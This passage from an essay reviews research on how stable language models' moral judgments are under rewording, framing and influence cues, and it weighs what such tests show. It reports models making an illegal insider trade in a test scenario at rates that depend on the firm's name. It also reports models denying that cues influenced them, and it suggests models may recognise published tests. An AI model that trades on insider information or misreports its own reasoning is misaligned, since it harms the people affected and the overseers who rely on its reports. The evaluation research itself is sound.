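Insider trading is a clearer case because it is illegal. Libert and colleagues reused a 2024 scenario by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a model trades shares for a struggling firm and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. They changed the names, formatting or wording and ran each version 300 times on seven models.

Llama 3.3 70B made the illegal trade in 43% of runs when the firm's name was Meridian Partners, 53% when it was Granite Capital, 77% when it was WhiteStone and 88% when it was Phoenix Asset Management. Identical batches of 300 runs differed by only 3 to 10 points, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap. Since a firm's name is no reason to obey or break the law, the gap is good evidence of brittleness. Rewording the messages had even larger effects across the models, but these are harder to interpret because some rewrites also changed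 small details, such as the size of the loss on a share.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b never made the trade in any version of the scenario. According to Libert and colleagues, the models may reject insider trading however it is presented, or training may have taught them to recognise this published scenario and refuse. Only the first explanation would give much reason to expect them to refuse a crime that no researcher has written about.

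### When a change of verdict is justified

Some of the changes in the Reddit study should affect the verdict. One of the persuasive additions, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", is evidence of a pattern that many people would hold against the narrator.

Other additions are harder to classify. In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. The new sentence doesn't change what he said to her, so it shouldn't affect a judgment of whether he should have said it, but his lack of doubt might be relevant to a judgment of his character. A tester has to decide which judgment the model is making before calling the changed verdict a failure.

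Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that point of view can also be morally relevant, because it can change how intentional an act seems or how close the reader feels to the people involved. It may affect credibility too, since people tend to describe their own conflicts in ways that flatter themselves. But discounting the narrator's account for bias doesn't explain how verdicts changed when a neutral voice told the same story. That should have led to fewer verdicts against the original narrator and more against the other party. Instead, verdicts against either party alone became rarer, and verdicts against everyone or no one became more common.

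A useful test is whether someone could sensibly cite the altered detail to defend the new verdict. They could cite "he did it again", for example, but not "his employer is called Phoenix".

By this rule, some reported failures are doubtful. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark called FRAGILE from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reframed each case in ways meant to preserve the facts, and three small models changed 28.6% of their decisions. The researchers also tested plain paraphrases. These are averages across the three models:

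| Framing | Decisions changed by framing | Decisions changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Language that favours certain values | 41.1% | 20.3% |
| Emphasis on short-term or long-term effects | 30.4% | 19.7% |
| More vivid language | 13.3% | 14.6% |

Paraphrases alone changed about 18% of decisions, so the framing added roughly ten percentage points. Some of those additional changes could be justified. One frame turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out the harm, the main reason for removing the post. Emphasis on timing had its largest effect in medical triage, where doctors are supposed to consider urgency. It changed 78.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions there. Vivid language adds the least to the facts, and it changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. Every frame favoured the option that the model had first rejected, so the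 results don't show how often a randomly chosen frame would change a decision.

People show framing effects too. In a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble with the same expected result. When the description instead said that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, most preferred the gamble. This inconsistency is a mistake, because both descriptions refer to the same outcome, but few people would conclude from it that humans have no moral competence.

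### Pushing a model both ways

A model can look impartial until someone tries to influence it. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two groups to save from death, for example three young people or four old ones. They then added a cue such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, and tested a matched version that named the other group.

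The cues moved choices by an average of 15 percentage points on this task, compared with 1.1 points for a plain rerun. The effect was similar on two existing tests, one of social stereotypes and one of everyday dilemmas. In an extreme case from the stereotype test, DeepSeek V3.2 initially chose one group 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would do changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

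Pushing both ways also revealed preferences that the original score did not show. In 44% of the life-saving conditions where a model had favoured neither group, it was significantly easier to push the model towards one group than the other. In nearly 18% of the significant effects on this task, asking the model to favour a group made it favour that group less. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, three quarters of the significant effects were reversed in this way.

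Whether a model should respond to a cue such as a user's preference depends on the decision. That preference is a good reason for choosing a restaurant but not for choosing whose life to save.

Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of the trials where a cue had backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. Many of these denials may be true, even though they look like a failure of self-knowledge. Suppose a cue towards group A lowers the rate of choosing A from 50% to 35%. In 100 runs, the model chooses B 65 times, but it would have chosen B in about 50 of those anyway. The cue changed only about 15 choices, and neither the model nor the researchers can tell which ones. Comparing rates over many runs shows that the cue had an effect, but it can't show that a particular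 denial is false.

### Noticing what matters

A model may change its verdict while still identifying the same moral considerations. Kilov and colleagues tested this identification separately with MORPH-1K, their set of 1,000 moral scenarios. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each scenario, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant details to the scenario or put an emotional story or an unrelated chat before it.

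The number of features listed changed significantly in most combinations of model and disturbance, but their content stayed similar. Average similarity between the lists was 0.80 to 0.86 for the eight models, at least 0.16 above what each model scored on unrelated scenarios. A much weaker half-billion-parameter model scored close to the unrelated level in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

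The result is encouraging, but an average can hide the loss of one important feature. If a model lists ten features, then repeats nine exactly but drops the fact that the victim is a child, the missing feature might still score 0.6 against its nearest match, making the average 0.96. Kilov and colleagues accept that the changes in number could reflect moral changes that their measure is too coarse to detect. They also didn't compare two sets of answers to the same clean scenario, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.86 and 1 comes from the disturbance.

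MORPH-1K and the Reddit study don't contradict each other. The models in MORPH-1K were newer and used a lot of reasoning, and listing considerations is easier than weighing them. In a close case, a model could list the same considerations twice but reach different verdicts because it gave one of them slightly more weight the second time.

### The dispute over moral competence

Researchers disagree about what such results show about models' moral abilities. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, explains that performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model could instead imitate the surface of moral reasoning, which Haas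 and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

They argue that familiar test questions can't settle the matter, because models' training data includes the questions and published commentary on them. They call for adversarial tests with unfamiliar cases, varied wording and formats, and changes to both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse may be fine if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week shouldn't affect the judgment. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, doesn't think current systems are morally competent but says future ones might be.

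Libert and colleagues want to test for coherence before asking which values a model has. They set four conditions, the first being that a verdict should survive rewording. It may change once as the stakes rise, but shouldn't change back. It shouldn't split almost evenly across repeated runs. And when everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model should choose that option. They tested nine models on three scenarios, with five wordings, five levels of stakes and 100 runs of each combination. No model met all four conditions in every scenario, and in the worst case rewording changed how often a model chose an option by 99 percentage points.

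They conclude that agents built on language models are not currently the kind of thing that can be aligned. Three scenarios, all designed so that both options are defensible, are too little evidence for that conclusion. A small bias in wording has the most effect in close cases, as Huang's model of yes/no questions showed. The coin-flip condition is also questionable, because choosing at random may be reasonable when two options are equally good. Hospitals might even prefer a lottery between two patients with equal claims to one bed.

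In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) also argue that coherence has to come before alignment. They told three small models to reason within one ethical school, such as utilitarianism, and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers they compared. But the questions in each set raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers may have been appropriate.

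Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the pessimism about models' moral reasoning is overdone. They re-examined *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark in which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Leading models' essays covered only about 70% of those points. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists instead, the lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points broke the benchmark's rule about generality. Rewriting those points to follow the rule raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18 percentage points.

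This is a good criticism of the benchmark, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. The list from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 83.6%. Either small models contain nearly as much knowledge of ethics as large ones, or a long list of general considerations matches almost any answer key. Scoring each list against the philosophers' points for a different dilemma would help distinguish these explanations, much as Kilov and colleagues compared answers to unrelated scenarios.

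Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the relevant considerations from organising them into a sound answer. Their results mostly concern the first, while Libert and colleagues measured what models chose to do. A model could know almost every consideration a philosopher would raise and still weigh them differently depending on how the prompt is worded.

### What instability shows

When a question has only one right answer, instability proves that the model is sometimes wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the answer. Suppose the firm's name makes no difference to whether Llama should make the insider trade. Llama made it in about 66% of runs across the Meridian and Phoenix versions, so its error rate is about 66% if the trade is wrong and about 34% if it is right.

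No such minimum applies when several verdicts are reasonable. A model that blames both partners in a quarrel in one run and neither in the next may have given two defensible answers. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed no one were among the most fragile, and the model's verdict on a dilemma was more likely to flip if it already varied between plain reruns. We would expect both results if many of the flips came from close cases.

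A model can make a proven error and still be competent, just as a good judge can give a harsher sentence when tired. But a model that can weigh reasons properly but often fails to isn't safe to rely on. Instability is therefore strong evidence against trusting a model with a decision and weaker evidence that it lacks moral understanding. The evidence is stronger when the case is clear, the altered detail is obviously irrelevant and the failure recurs over many runs. The company-name result meets all three conditions for Llama 3.3, though only in one scenario.

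### What stability shows

Stability is some evidence of competence, because a model that tracks moral reasons should ignore irrelevant details. But a model can also be stable because it refuses everything, follows one crude rule, recognises the test or gives the same bland answer each time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the nine models on the data-policy scenario, even though its firmness was sometimes misplaced. In some versions, the legal team warned that the company's internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online, but Claude still insisted on giving out the details. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models to raise this score could make them rigid, and they recommend using the score as a check rather than a training goal.

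Stability in one setting may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 scored a perfect 1.00 on the chemical spill scenario and 0.36 on the data policy one. It is also the model whose insider trading depended on the firm's name. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes models that gave consistent answers within a values questionnaire, but those answers predicted almost nothing about how the models would judge concrete cases.

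A better test also changes relevant details and checks that the verdict changes too. This catches the bland answer and the crude rule, but not the inverted model from the start of this section. That model changes its verdict at exactly the same points as a model with the opposite, kinder values, just as a sadist has to notice suffering to enjoy it. Consistency and sensitivity together show that a model detects what matters, but not whether it treats those details as reasons for or against an action.

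### What a moral evaluation needs

Libert and colleagues' fourth condition, which they describe as their only normative commitment, does distinguish a model from its opposite. If a model usually chooses the option everyone prefers, its opposite would usually reject that option. But people want different things in most real disputes, so the condition covers few of them, and an evaluation also needs standards for what counts as a good reason.

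Some standards are widely acceptable, such as the rule that an act shouldn't become easier to justify if it does more harm and no more good than before. Others need experts to write them, as in *MoReBench*, and someone has to check the experts' work. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) reviews 69 papers and argues for judging whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent instead of whether its verdict matches an answer key. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) likewise objects that predicting people's verdicts isn't the same as reasoning well.

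The tester should also check whether a stated reason affects the verdict. Suppose a model's verdict is that a nurse should report a colleague, and its stated reason is that the colleague's mistake put a patient in danger. The tester then changes the case so that the same mistake endangers nobody. If the verdict stays the same but the stated reason changes, the danger may never have affected the verdict. This result isn't conclusive, because there can be several sufficient reasons to report a mistake, but the tester can remove those one at a time too.

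Format also needs care here. RIET Lab's *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) tested whether twelve leading models could apply a moral principle step by step. Follow-up experiments suggested that much of their poor performance came from the required output format and the task's framing.

Because reasonable people disagree about some moral questions, evaluators can divide the questions before the test into those with one defensible verdict and those with several. They can mark a verdict wrong on the first kind. On the second, they can accept any defensible verdict and check whether the model describes the opposing case fairly and treats similar cases alike. Haas and colleagues say that moral standards vary so much between cultures and areas of life that developing culturally specific tests may require a joint global effort.

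Researchers disagree about how firm a model should be on contested questions. Libert and colleagues mark models down for indecision. Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* raises the opposite worry, that leading models generate statements of inner conflict about a hard trade-off and then make sweeping choices anyway. The right standard probably depends on the job. Someone asking for advice about a dying parent should hear that thoughtful people disagree. But two customers with the same claim should get the same refund, even if the company could reasonably have chosen a different policy.

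Deciding which disagreements are reasonable is a moral judgment. If a panel of twenty ethicists splits eleven to nine, evaluators have good reason to accept both answers, but a vote of nineteen to one doesn't prove the majority right, since large majorities have defended slavery. Evaluators therefore need to publish their reasons for each list of acceptable verdicts, so that people who disagree can challenge the list.
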